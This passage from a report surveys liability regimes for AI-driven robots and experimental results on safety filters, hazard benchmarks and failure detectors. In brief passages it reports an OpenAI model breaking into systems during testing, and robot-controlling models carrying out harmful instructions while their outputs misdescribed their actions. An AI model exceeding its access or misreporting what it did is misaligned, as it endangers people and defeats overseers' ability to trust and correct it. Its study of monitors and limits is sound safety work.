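That reply is convincing about the reasons behind a single movement, but a maker can learn a great deal without knowing them. Uber could have moved a dummy across a test track, as Rane pointed out, and Figure's own impact tests allegedly measured how hard its robot could hit. A maker and a visitor who meets the robot in a hallway may be equally ignorant today, but only the maker can run ten thousand trials to find out more. Rachum-Twaig's patching duty depends on this difference, and the article accepts that if anyone could come to understand the risks, it would be the designers.

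### Ultrahazardous activity or ordinary negligence

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, for which "ultrahazardous" is the older term. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes treating advanced AI as one of these activities. The article followed a series of break-ins by an OpenAI model during testing, including one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible.

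Under Porcaro's proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from either. Juries would no longer have to study current research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Porcaro concedes that the proposal faces a legal obstacle, because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage, and hacking mostly causes financial loss and data theft.

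Robots overcome that obstacle because they can hit people, but Rachum-Twaig's doubt about whether they are dangerous enough remains. Courts also consider whether an activity is in common use, which is why driving doesn't count as ultrahazardous even though it kills many people. A humanoid that a few laboratories are testing might qualify, but one found in a tenth of kitchens probably wouldn't. The doctrine may suit robots best while they are experimental and least understood.

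Ramakrishnan's 2026 law-review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence instead. It deals with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. Developers often build VLAs on top of them. One of the article's arguments is that a risky activity may benefit people who don't pay for it. For example, a robot that lifts patients may save nurses from back injuries, but the manufacturer won't be paid for all of that benefit. If the manufacturer has to pay for every patient the robot drops, it may withdraw a robot that does more good than harm. A court deciding whether the manufacturer was negligent can take the benefit to nurses into account.

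Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would make negligence easier to prove. If an AI system does something that would be close to a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or clearly falls short of the safe performance people are entitled to expect, the victim's case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A robot that punched a guest would probably qualify. Abungu's proposal would get the guest past the duty stage of the lawsuit, but the guest would still have to prove breach. Ramakrishnan's doctrine would make that easier, though the jury could still find that the maker had been careful.

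This leaves the jury with the same problem the Hand formula has when nobody knows P, the probability of harm, but jurors now hear the maker's account of what it did. A maker that kept no records and ran few tests would have little to tell them.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing them, which conflicts with Shavell's reply. Rane made a similar point about makers who would rather not know. Shavell's argument assumes that what the maker pays depends only on the harm, but in a lawsuit an internal report about a dangerous tendency can help the victim prove what caused the injury, and may lead a jury to add punitive damages. Under strict liability the maker can't escape by pleading ignorance, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event isn't enough, and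 that government bodies or neutral experts should check whether developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

### Sharing the loss among operator, victim and manufacturer

In 2021, the law and economics scholars Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi proposed a rule called manufacturer residual liability, which combines negligence with strict liability. It applies to robots that have a human operator, even one who only maintains the robot and responds to its warnings. The manufacturer pays if a court finds that both the operator and the victim were careful.

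| Operator | Victim | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Careful | Operator |
| Careful | Careless | Victim |
| Careless | Careless | Operator, victim or both |
| Careful | Careful | Manufacturer |

When the operator and the victim were both careless, who bears the loss depends on the local version of negligence law. Some versions make the operator pay for everything, some give the victim no compensation, and some divide the loss according to how careless each person was. Guerra, Parisi and Pi found that, in their model, the choice between these versions does not affect how carefully people behave.

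Suppose a hospital runs a robot porter exactly as instructed, and the robot drives into a visitor who is standing still. Under this rule the manufacturer pays, even if nobody can find a defect. Under Rachum-Twaig's proposal, if the manufacturer had met its three duties, the visitor would have to prove that somebody was careless.

The rule gives the hospital a reason to maintain the robot, respond to its alerts and keep it out of places it wasn't designed for, because a careful operator pays nothing. Visitors have a similar reason to watch where they walk. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful, so it can reduce what it pays only by making the robot safer. Courts don't have to decide how much safety research would have been enough, which they are badly placed to judge.

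The model expresses the manufacturer's choice in a simple way. Let r be its spending on research. The expected cost of the accidents that remain is A/r, where A depends on how much people use the robot, how careful they are and how bad the injuries are. The manufacturer therefore minimises

r + A/r

which is lowest when r = √A. If A is 400, measured in units that give costs in millions of dollars, the best choice is to spend $20 million on research and pay $20 million for accidents, or $40 million in all. Spending only $10 million on research leaves $40 million in accidents, and spending $40 million leaves $10 million. Either way the total is $50 million. Because the manufacturer bears both costs, what is cheapest for the manufacturer is also cheapest for society. The formula implies that doubling research halves the cost of accidents. Guerra, Parisi and Pi assumed this to keep the algebra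 manageable, and nobody has shown that it holds for robots.

A weakness of the rule is that a careful hospital pays nothing for accidents, so it has no reason to run its robots less often. The manufacturer can correct this by charging for use. If its customers run the robots for 50 million hours, a $20 million accident bill comes to 40 cents an hour, and the robots can record the hours themselves. The hospital will then leave a robot in its dock when an errand is worth less than the charge. Bystanders don't pay the charge, so they have no reason to spend less time near robots. Guerra, Parisi and Pi accept this and call their rule second-best.

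They also expect manufacturers to replace dangerous old robots, for example by leasing robots instead of selling them or by giving away updates. And because a manufacturer pays less if it can prove that the operator was careless, they expect it to install black boxes and decision logs, which would produce the recordings that investigators need. But the manufacturer would control those recordings and would have much more reason to search them for a nurse ignoring an alert than for its own mistakes, so the rule would have to be accompanied by a law on access to them.

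The rule also covers only harm that results from a robot's decisions. If a mechanical part fails, ordinary product liability applies. This boundary is hard to apply when nobody can explain the accident. Figure's robot may have punched the refrigerator because of its learned policy or because of a bad cable. If it had hit a person, a court would have had to determine the cause before deciding which rule applied. No country has adopted manufacturer residual liability, so there is no evidence yet on whether companies would respond as the model predicts.

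### What an insurer would charge

Compulsory insurance could pay victims without an inquiry into fault. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended it for certain kinds of robot, together with a compensation fund and limits on the liability of producers who paid in. Rachum-Twaig sees the attraction, since an insurer that pays for every injury doesn't have to ask what anyone could have foreseen. But Rachum-Twaig also raises objections. People may take less care if the insurer always pays. A robot might have an American manufacturer, a British operator and a Japanese user, and the scheme would work properly only if all three countries adopted it. It is also unclear which of the three parties should buy the policy.

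The most serious objection is that insurers won't know what to charge. A fair premium is the probability of a claim times its average size, plus the insurer's costs, so insurers need P and L, the same unknown values that the Hand formula requires. In the earlier example of padded arms, a fair premium for the head injury could be $4,000 or $4.

Insurers have some experience with poorly understood risks. They can begin with a high price, cap what they will pay, exclude certain uses and revise the terms each year as claims come in. Identical robots make this harder because they can all fail at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone this year. If the injuries are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than twenty. If the danger is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty update makes every robot injure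 someone, the average is still ten, but the insurer can't rely on it, because there will probably be no claims and there may be 10,000.

Robots that learn separately in each home are less likely to fail all at once, but an insurer learns less about the other robots from a claim involving one of them. An insurer might therefore prefer a company that releases each update to a few hundred robots before sending it to the rest. This precaution would be useful, and the insurer could ask for it without understanding how the robots choose their actions.

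Rachum-Twaig thinks insurance could work for self-driving cars, which create risks similar to those of ordinary cars, and for medical robots in countries where everyone has health cover. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

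### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union has written parts of both approaches into law, in several acts that take effect on different dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules for defective products |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for certain products, and matching rules for machinery |

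The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so a robot sold before then stays under the old rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date.

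Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but does have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. This liability is narrower than strict liability for everything a robot does. If the robot porter wasn't defective, the visitor it hit would get no compensation under the directive.

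Under the directive, a court judging whether a product is defective has to consider how the product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A robot's maker could not then avoid responsibility by arguing that the robot was designed to behave in ways no one could foresee.

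A manufacturer remains responsible for as long as it controls the product, for example by being able to send it updates. It can be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one the robot needed to stay safe, which comes close to Rachum-Twaig's patching duty. If an update or continuous learning changes the robot substantially, the robot legally counts as newly put on the market when the change happens, as DataGuidance explains. The manufacturer then can't defend itself by proving that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

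The rules on proof matter most for unexplainable behaviour. A court has to presume a defect in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The injured person shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- The injured person shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

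A home robot that punched a guest while folding towels would probably count as an obvious malfunction. The kick in Xinjiang would be harder to classify that way, because the robot was performing the routine its programmers had given it. Under European rules, the boy's family would more likely have argued that a robot doing martial arts near a crowd should be able to detect a child.

Under a further rule, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely. The recitals mention AI systems in particular, and the injured person doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. Courts decide case by case whether the difficulty is great enough. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions, so a robot's opacity is now a problem for the manufacturer as well as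 for the injured person.

In most countries the manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. For unexplainable robots, this defence may succeed less often than makers hope, because trials can reveal that a robot sometimes strikes out even if nobody can explain why.

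The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. If Rachum-Twaig's security robot locked a family member in the house for an afternoon, that person could probably claim only if it damaged their health.

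### Safety rules for machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, sets duties that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. Several resemble Rachum-Twaig's. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Most machines need an emergency stop. Autonomous mobile machines may also need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it from a distance.

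These duties don't entirely replace foresight, because the manufacturer's risk assessment must still cover hazards that are foreseeable as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intended. A "defined task" is also easy to write down for an arm that packs boxes, but much harder for a humanoid that accepts any spoken request.

The regulation requires an outside assessment, not one by the manufacturer, for safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The same applies to learning safety systems built into a machine. An example would be a camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops the robot's arm when it detects one. A VLA that decides how to fold a towel, with a conventional safety filter checking its commands,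 apparently wouldn't need this assessment, because the filter performs the safety function.

That division follows the safety engineer's view that people need to be sure of the limits, but not of the policy inside them. It gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned models out of their safety systems. But it is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learned from data before sale and then stopped learning. If it doesn't, a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the weights, even though the frozen model is just as opaque as one that still learns.

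The regulation also leaves out many of the robots discussed so far. It doesn't cover ordinary road vehicles, which have their own rules, or household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid that folds laundry and connects to the internet might count as such an appliance, in which case other product-safety laws would apply. Lawyers will have to work out how general-purpose robots fit into categories written for single-purpose appliances such as washing machines.

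### What changed in 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets further requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were delayed.

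The same amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main system to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules for one machine. The European Commission now has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to follow the regulation's existing safety requirements, and they may use standards written for the AI Act to help show compliance. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, observes that the lawmakers' stated aim was to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

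Medical devices remain in the AI Act's main system, so many surgical robots will come under its high-risk rules in August 2028. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before then, the amendment lets it keep selling that model without meeting the rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This spares companies a costly redesign, but it also rewards them for leaving old designs alone.

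These European rules apply mainly to manufacturers. A spa that ignored its robots' alarms, or a parent who left one in charge of a baby, would usually face their own country's ordinary negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

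In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, as calls for new legislation grew. A few days later, the parties that support the Commission's president split over the question in a parliamentary debate. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm in the same way as makers of other products. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules, although parts of it had yet to take effect.

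## Do outside limits hold for robots run by learned models?

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a VLA apparently needs no outside assessment as long as a conventional safety filter checks its commands. This exemption makes sense only if the filter works. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested safety filters on robots, most of them run by learned policies, and counted the collisions that still happened. Most of the tests were in simulation, and the robot usually had to avoid an object on a table, not a person.

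### Guarding five parts of an arm

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used the VLA π0.5 to run a simulated arm that moved objects around a table. Each scene contained one "hazard", an object unrelated to the task that the arm had to leave alone.

At the start of a run, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, names the hazard. A second learned model finds the hazard in the camera images, and the filter uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid, an egg-like volume, around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Twenty times a second, the filter checks the policy's command against a barrier condition for each of these five, and changes the command only as much as needed to meet the conditions. Every fifth step, it also measures how far points on the hazard have shifted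 in the camera image and moves the hazard's ellipsoid by the same amount, without changing its size or tilt.

Agarwal and Raghunathan ran each of six conditions 624 times. The hazard stood still, moved in a circle with a radius of 25 mm, moved back and forth over 300 mm, or slid away by 50, 150 or 300 mm and stopped. When it moved, it did so at 50 mm/s, about a thirtieth of the walking speed that engineers have to assume for people in a factory.

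On average, the filter cut collisions from 65.62% of runs to 27.27%. The share of runs in which the arm completed its task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. The filter reduced collisions most when the hazard stood still (from 83.49% to 21.15%) and least when the hazard moved back and forth (from 59.62% to 36.54%).

These figures count a run as a collision if the hazard moved more than about a millimetre, so many of the collisions were slight. In separate tests with stationary hazards, the median shift in a collision was 147.7 mm without a filter and 32.5 mm with five guarded ellipsoids. Across the six conditions, the share of runs in which the robot itself touched the hazard fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. Something else must have moved the hazard in the other collisions, perhaps an object in the gripper, since the ellipsoids cover the arm but not what it carries.

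The researchers also tested a small real arm on four tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, while a bottle or box blocked its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. Sixteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the drop in contact is large and agrees with the simulation.

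### Why collisions remain

A barrier condition guarantees that the guarded volumes never touch the hazard if the hazard stands still, the measurements are exact, the arm moves as the model predicts, and a safe command always exists. Agarwal and Raghunathan acknowledge that their working system does not fully meet any of these four assumptions.

The filter estimates the hazard's shape once, from the parts visible to the cameras at the start. It updates the hazard's position only every quarter of a second, during which the hazard can move 12.5 mm. The barrier condition has no term for the hazard's speed, which a filter must account for when a person walks towards the robot. When the hazard was moving, the tracked position was off by almost 50 mm on average.

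The filter has no guarded volume around the elbow or upper arm. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions with stationary hazards from 31.31% to 25.19%, so covering more of the arm might help further. The filter also predicts how the forearm will move when the gripper follows a command, but the arm's controller may use a different combination of joint movements than the filter predicted.

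The least reassuring detail is that when the filter finds no command that satisfies all five conditions, it records the problem and passes the policy's own command through. This leaves the arm unprotected when protection is likely to matter. A programmer could change this, for example by adding the kind of verified stopping movement that Römer and colleagues use.

Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured how much poor perception contributed to collisions, using the condition in which the hazard slides 300 mm away. Without a filter, the arm collided in 45.99% of runs. With the filter relying on cameras and tracking, it collided in 22.44%. When the simulator supplied the hazard's true shape and position, it still collided in 18.43%. Perfect perception would therefore have prevented about four of the remaining 22 collisions per hundred runs, and most of the rest must have come from the other weaknesses.

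Perception was easy in this test, though, because every scene contained one designated hazard and, where applicable, the vision-language model chose from a short list of candidates. In six of the 624 runs, the model still produced a plausible phrase for the wrong object, and the filter guarded that object instead of the hazard. These errors could not be detected from the overall collision rate, which was the same as when the researchers supplied corrected descriptions.

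### Reading the target from the policy

A filter doesn't have to identify the hazard if it treats everything except the robot's target as an obstacle, but it does have to know what the target is. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified the target using π0.5 itself. The model contains many attention heads, small components that determine how heavily each part of an image counts in the next calculation. The researchers recorded all the heads during four runs and picked the one that gave the most weight to the object the arm was heading for.

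Reading that head takes less than a millisecond. The filter removes the object with the most attention from its list of obstacles and keeps the gripper away from the rest. If no object gets clearly more attention than the others, the filter keeps the gripper away from all of them. If no safe movement exists, it stops the arm.

In four sets of simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the collision rate averaged about 27% with the attention filter and 76% without a filter. A simpler filter, which used only the obstacle's starting position, averaged 71%. The simpler filter did better when the obstacles stood still, at about 21% compared with 27% for the attention filter, but it had exact positions from the simulator. The gain with moving obstacles therefore comes mainly from updating the obstacle's position. As with the earlier filter, some collisions involved unguarded parts of the arm.

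This design gives up some of the independence that makes outside limits attractive. If the policy mistakes a sleeping cat for the cushion it has to fetch, its attention will probably be on the cat, so the filter will stop treating the cat as an obstacle. Park and colleagues did not test such a case, but they found that runs were more likely to fail when the attention head gave little weight to the right object early on. The filter may therefore get its worst information when the policy is already going wrong.

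### Limits in ordinary language

A household might want to set its own limits, such as telling the robot to keep away from a particular vase. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A neural network estimates whether a proposed movement will lead to a violation of the instruction. If the estimated safety is too low, the filter generates several alternatives and picks the acceptable one closest to the original command.

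The simulated robot's task controller ignored the instructions, so any avoidance came from the filter. In a pick-and-place task using camera images, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46%, but also reduced completed tasks from 100% to 40%. It did worse in a wiping task, where collisions fell only from 84% to 72% and the share of dirt wiped up fell from 62% to about 6%. When the simulator supplied exact positions, collisions in the wiping task fell to 48%, so working from images caused much of the difficulty.

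The filter responded to the words. In a separate test, the researchers steered the arm towards either a named object or an unnamed one. The arm touched the unnamed object in 74% of runs and the named one in 26%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, it touched the named object in 52% of runs.

Unlike the barrier conditions described earlier, this filter has no formula that an engineer can check by hand. Its safety assessments come from a learned model that is opaque, like π0.5, and takes its input from π0.5's image and language layers.

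Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether an existing vision-language model could provide the judgement. They showed eleven models images from simulated runs and asked whether the robot had disturbed an object it had to avoid. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations. Two models detected none. Another detected 85.6% but also raised false alarms on 64% of the harmless images, which would often stop a robot needlessly.

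### What a filter costs

A filter that pushes the arm off its path can leave the policy in positions that were not in its training data, so Römer and colleagues use a filter that brakes the arm along its path instead. They tested it on diffusion policies, which, like π0.5, generate movements from random noise, and on a small VLA. A real arm took blocks from a moving hand, put a forkful of food into a mouth, and sorted blocks while a person reached for some of them. In the measured feeding runs, the mouth was a hole in a printed face. The filter forbade contact in the sorting task and limited the energy of contact in the other two tasks, to as little as a thousandth of a joule for the fork.

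The policies completed 79% of the runs without the filter and 80% with it. They broke a safety limit in every run without the filter and in none with it. On the sorting task, they completed only 43% of runs with a barrier filter that steered the arm away from the person, compared with 80% with braking.

Braking works well when the obstacle is a hand that will soon move away. But if a vase stands between the robot and the shelf, braking alone will leave the arm stopped in front of it. To reach the shelf, the arm has to leave its path and go around the vase.

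In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case on a real arm. They placed an obstacle in the arm's direct path while two VLAs used it to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. With no filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. A barrier filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 then completed only 5% of its tasks. GR00T N1.5, the other VLA, completed 40%, down from 70% on the drawer task without the filter.

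The researchers then trained the same models on more varied demonstrations. In one version, people did the task along curved or sideways paths with nothing in the way. In another, they went over an obstacle or to either side of it. With the filter still running, both models completed between 65% and 90% of their tasks without a collision. The total number of demonstrations had not changed, so the improvement came from their variety. This precaution is practical because a maker can collect such demonstrations without knowing which obstacles a home will contain.

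π0.5 still needed the filter despite its varied training. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, the model avoided a collision in only 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones. With the filter on, it avoided collisions in every run. However, the obstacles stood still, and each was placed where a detector could find it before the run began.

People may also weaken a filter that makes their robot less useful. Someone whose robot completes only one task in twenty with the filter on has an obvious reason to switch the filter off. Precautions that keep the robot useful, such as varied demonstrations, therefore make people less likely to weaken or remove the others.

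### A metal object across two terminals

The tests so far treat danger as getting too close to something. In battery recycling, a metal object may do no harm near one terminal but can cause a short circuit if it comes near both at once. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated this danger with a VLA that carried a can past a battery. They counted a run as hazardous if the can came within 20 mm of both terminals.

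A monitor that responds only to contact misses most of this danger. In one set of tests, two thirds of the hazardous events involved no contact. The contact monitor overrode 9.7% of the robot's commands, which reduced the number of successful runs without changing the hazard rate.

A filter with an ordinary distance limit around each terminal worked as well as one with a special rule about both terminals, once the researchers had tuned the limit. The size of the margin mattered more than the form of the rule. Without a filter, 26.9% of runs were hazardous. A 10 mm limit around each terminal reduced this to 1.6%, as did a rule that applied only when the can was within 20 mm of both. With 5 mm margins, the hazard rate was 8.0% for the limit around each terminal and 31.2% for the rule about both.

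The robot's response to a rejected command mattered even more. With the two-terminal rule, a robot that backed away completed 42.7% of its tasks, nearly as many as with no filter, while one that held its position completed only 14.6%. The robot that held its position probably got stuck, since the filter rejected about a fifth of its commands, compared with one in fifty for the robot that backed away. Holding still also made the robot no safer here, although it is a common choice of safe state.

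Changing the command as little as possible also did badly, leaving 14.1% of runs hazardous. Cao and colleagues explain that a minimal correction keeps the can near the edge of the forbidden region, where small errors can push it inside. Most barrier filters, including those of Agarwal and Raghunathan and of Park and colleagues, make minimal corrections, which may explain some of their remaining collisions. The battery study used an approximate version of minimal correction, though, and a more exact one might do better.

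The simple distance limit worked because the researchers had already supplied the difficult facts, which were that the can conducts electricity, that the battery was charged, and where the terminals were. They also gave the filter the can's exact size. When they instead gave it a size estimate with a typical error of 10 mm, the hazard rate rose from 1.6% to 12.0%, a worse result than with a 20 mm error in the terminal positions. If the robot had been carrying a wooden spoon, the same movement would have been harmless, but the filter would still have stopped it. A person or program has to recognise what the robot is holding before a distance limit can be useful.

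### Harmless movements with harmful results

In a home, the same movement can be helpful or dangerous depending on the objects involved. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs on pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot inserts something into a harmless slot or a power socket. In another, it hands a baby a safe object or a dangerous one.

The researchers trained several VLAs on safe tasks only. As the models improved at these, they also improved at the dangerous ones. On a real arm, the VLA π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In trials with a soft mannequin in place of the baby, it handed over a safe object in 89% of cases and a dangerous one in 82%. The small gap suggests that the danger made little difference to what the robot did.

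Limits on force and speed would allow many of these movements, so Chen and colleagues tried a different kind of outside limit. A separate vision-language model checked the scene and the instruction, and held the arm still if it classed the task as dangerous. It caught 77% of the dangers on average across seven categories, including all the electrical and fire hazards. It caught none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a ring or a wallet, and it blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

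They had more success training the policy to refuse, by adding examples in which the arm starts to approach and then returns to its resting position. On the real arm, completion of dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and performance on safe tasks did not drop. But the examples came from the same set of scenarios as the tests, so the result doesn't show how the robot would respond to a danger outside that set. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs that looked alike. Training the policy to refuse is also not an outside limit, since the maker is again relying on what the policy has learned.

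*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLAs and twelve general vision-language models in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In one scene, the instruction is to close a microwave, but a cat is in the way of the door. The vision-language models controlled the robot arm by choosing from a menu of movements, such as picking something up.

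Seven of the eight VLAs never refrained from acting. The eighth stayed still in 4.4% of runs, but it couldn't complete even the harmless tasks. When the VLAs did little harm, it was because they were bad at the tasks. Extra training on harmless tasks made π0.5 more capable, and its rate of harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. This agrees with the result on paired tasks, so a clumsy robot's good safety record is weak evidence that a more skilful successor will be safe.

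The general models were much better at recognising danger, but only when someone asked. When asked directly, ten of the twelve classed more than 87% of the instructions as risky. When they controlled the arm, only two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, refused in more than 70% of runs. GPT-6 Luna classed 95.6% of the instructions as risky but caused harm in 63.4% of its runs. In about half of all harmful runs, the model's comments alongside its actions never mentioned the victim or the danger.

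Poisoning instructions, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, had the highest rate of harm, at 61.1% of runs. In one run with that instruction, Claude Fable 5.2 set the medicine down beside the baby, while its output described the movement as "staying clear of the baby". A distance filter would have allowed this, because the arm kept its distance and the danger came from where it left the bottle.

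Most of the models recognised the danger when asked, so a maker could add an inexpensive check that puts the question to the model separately before each task and blocks the task if the answer is yes. Chang and colleagues did not test such a check. They asked the direct question only about the hazardous scenes, so they don't report how often the models would have blocked a harmless task. They did find that reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

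### When the filter depends on a learned model

These experiments give no reason to doubt limits that require no recognition, such as a weak motor or a light curtain, but those limits are also the crudest. A robot that must work quickly among furniture, pets and people needs a filter that can distinguish the cup it should pick up from the hand beside it. All the filters in these experiments that used camera images relied on learned models to do so.

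Engineers can therefore confine a policy without understanding it, but only by using a second model that they may not understand either. The second model can still be worth having. Suppose a policy swings the arm towards a child once in 1,000 visits to a room, and the detector misses a child once in 100. If the two errors are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 100,000 visits. But if dim light causes both, the filter may fail most of the times the household needs it, and the rate could be close to one in 1,000. Filters that read π0.5's attention or reuse its image layers are especially prone to shared errors. A maker can reduce the overlap by giving the filter its own sensors, preferably ones that work in the dark.

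Under a more cautious rule, the filter approves a command only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the measurements. The robot then slows down as its information gets worse. This helps with blurred images and out-of-date maps, where the program can estimate its uncertainty. It does not help when a detector gives a wrong result with high confidence, because the set of states that the filter checks then leaves out the true one.

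An experiment could separate the two problems by testing the same filtered robot under two conditions. Both sets of runs would take place in homes where the robot had not trained, among moving dummies and pet-sized objects, some travelling as fast as a running child. In one set, markers on the dummies would give the filter their true positions. In the other, the filter would have only the robot's own sensors, and nobody would specify which objects to avoid. The filter would have to cover the whole arm and stop the robot safely when it found no permitted command.

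If harmful contacts were close to zero in both sets, outside limits would hold for learned policies, at least against blows and crushing. If they were close to zero only with the markers, the weak point would be the learned model that detects people. If they were common in both, the filter would need more work. Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulation fits this last case even though it used exact positions, but Römer and colleagues' results on a real arm suggest that a filter can do much better when its measurements are good. The researchers would have to count the medicine bottles separately, because a robot could pass this test and still leave a bottle in a cot.

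## Can anyone notice trouble and stop the robot in time?

If a safety filter misses a child or lets a medicine bottle through, somebody may still notice the problem and stop the robot. This is one of the main precautions left to operators and end-users, who can't redesign the robot. Two of the duties Rachum-Twaig proposes, to monitor the robot and to provide a brake, also depend on it. Stopping the robot prevents an injury only if someone can notice the trouble, decide to act and halt the robot before it does harm. The stop itself must also be harmless.

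### What a failure detector measures

A failure detector is a program that continuously scores how likely the robot is to fail at its task and sounds an alarm when the score gets too high. Unlike a filter, it doesn't correct commands.

Some detectors check the policy's planned movements. Many VLAs plan a stretch of movement, carry out the first part and then plan again, so the old and new plans overlap in time. If the old plan moves the gripper left and the new one moves it right at the same moment, the policy may be failing. Very small movements may mean that the robot has frozen, and very large ones that it is flailing.

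Other detectors use the policy's internal activity. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that turns the numbers in a VLA's last layer into a failure score. When the researchers plotted these numbers for ten simulated tasks, the failing runs gathered in one region, whatever the task. One run started outside that region and moved into it after the robot dropped a pot. The network learns from past runs which patterns go with failure, so it suits an opaque policy because nobody has to work out what the numbers mean. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, also feed their detector the policy's internal activity. They train it first on rough labels worked out from the warning signs in the policy's planned movements, and then on a small number of runs in which people have marked when the failure began.

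*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector built by a team that includes some of the researchers behind the braking filter described earlier. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the camera images are and how scattered the policy's possible movements are. To measure unfamiliarity, the team uses a network with fixed random weights to turn each image into a list of numbers, and trains a second network to reproduce those numbers on images from successful runs. The two networks' outputs nearly match on familiar images and differ more on unfamiliar ones. To measure scatter, the team has the policy generate many movements from the same image. The policy has two good plans if half the movements pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, but no good plan if they scatter in all directions. FIPER raises an alarm only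 when both measures are high, because policies can often cope with an unfamiliar image or a brief period of scattered movements.

### Setting the alarm

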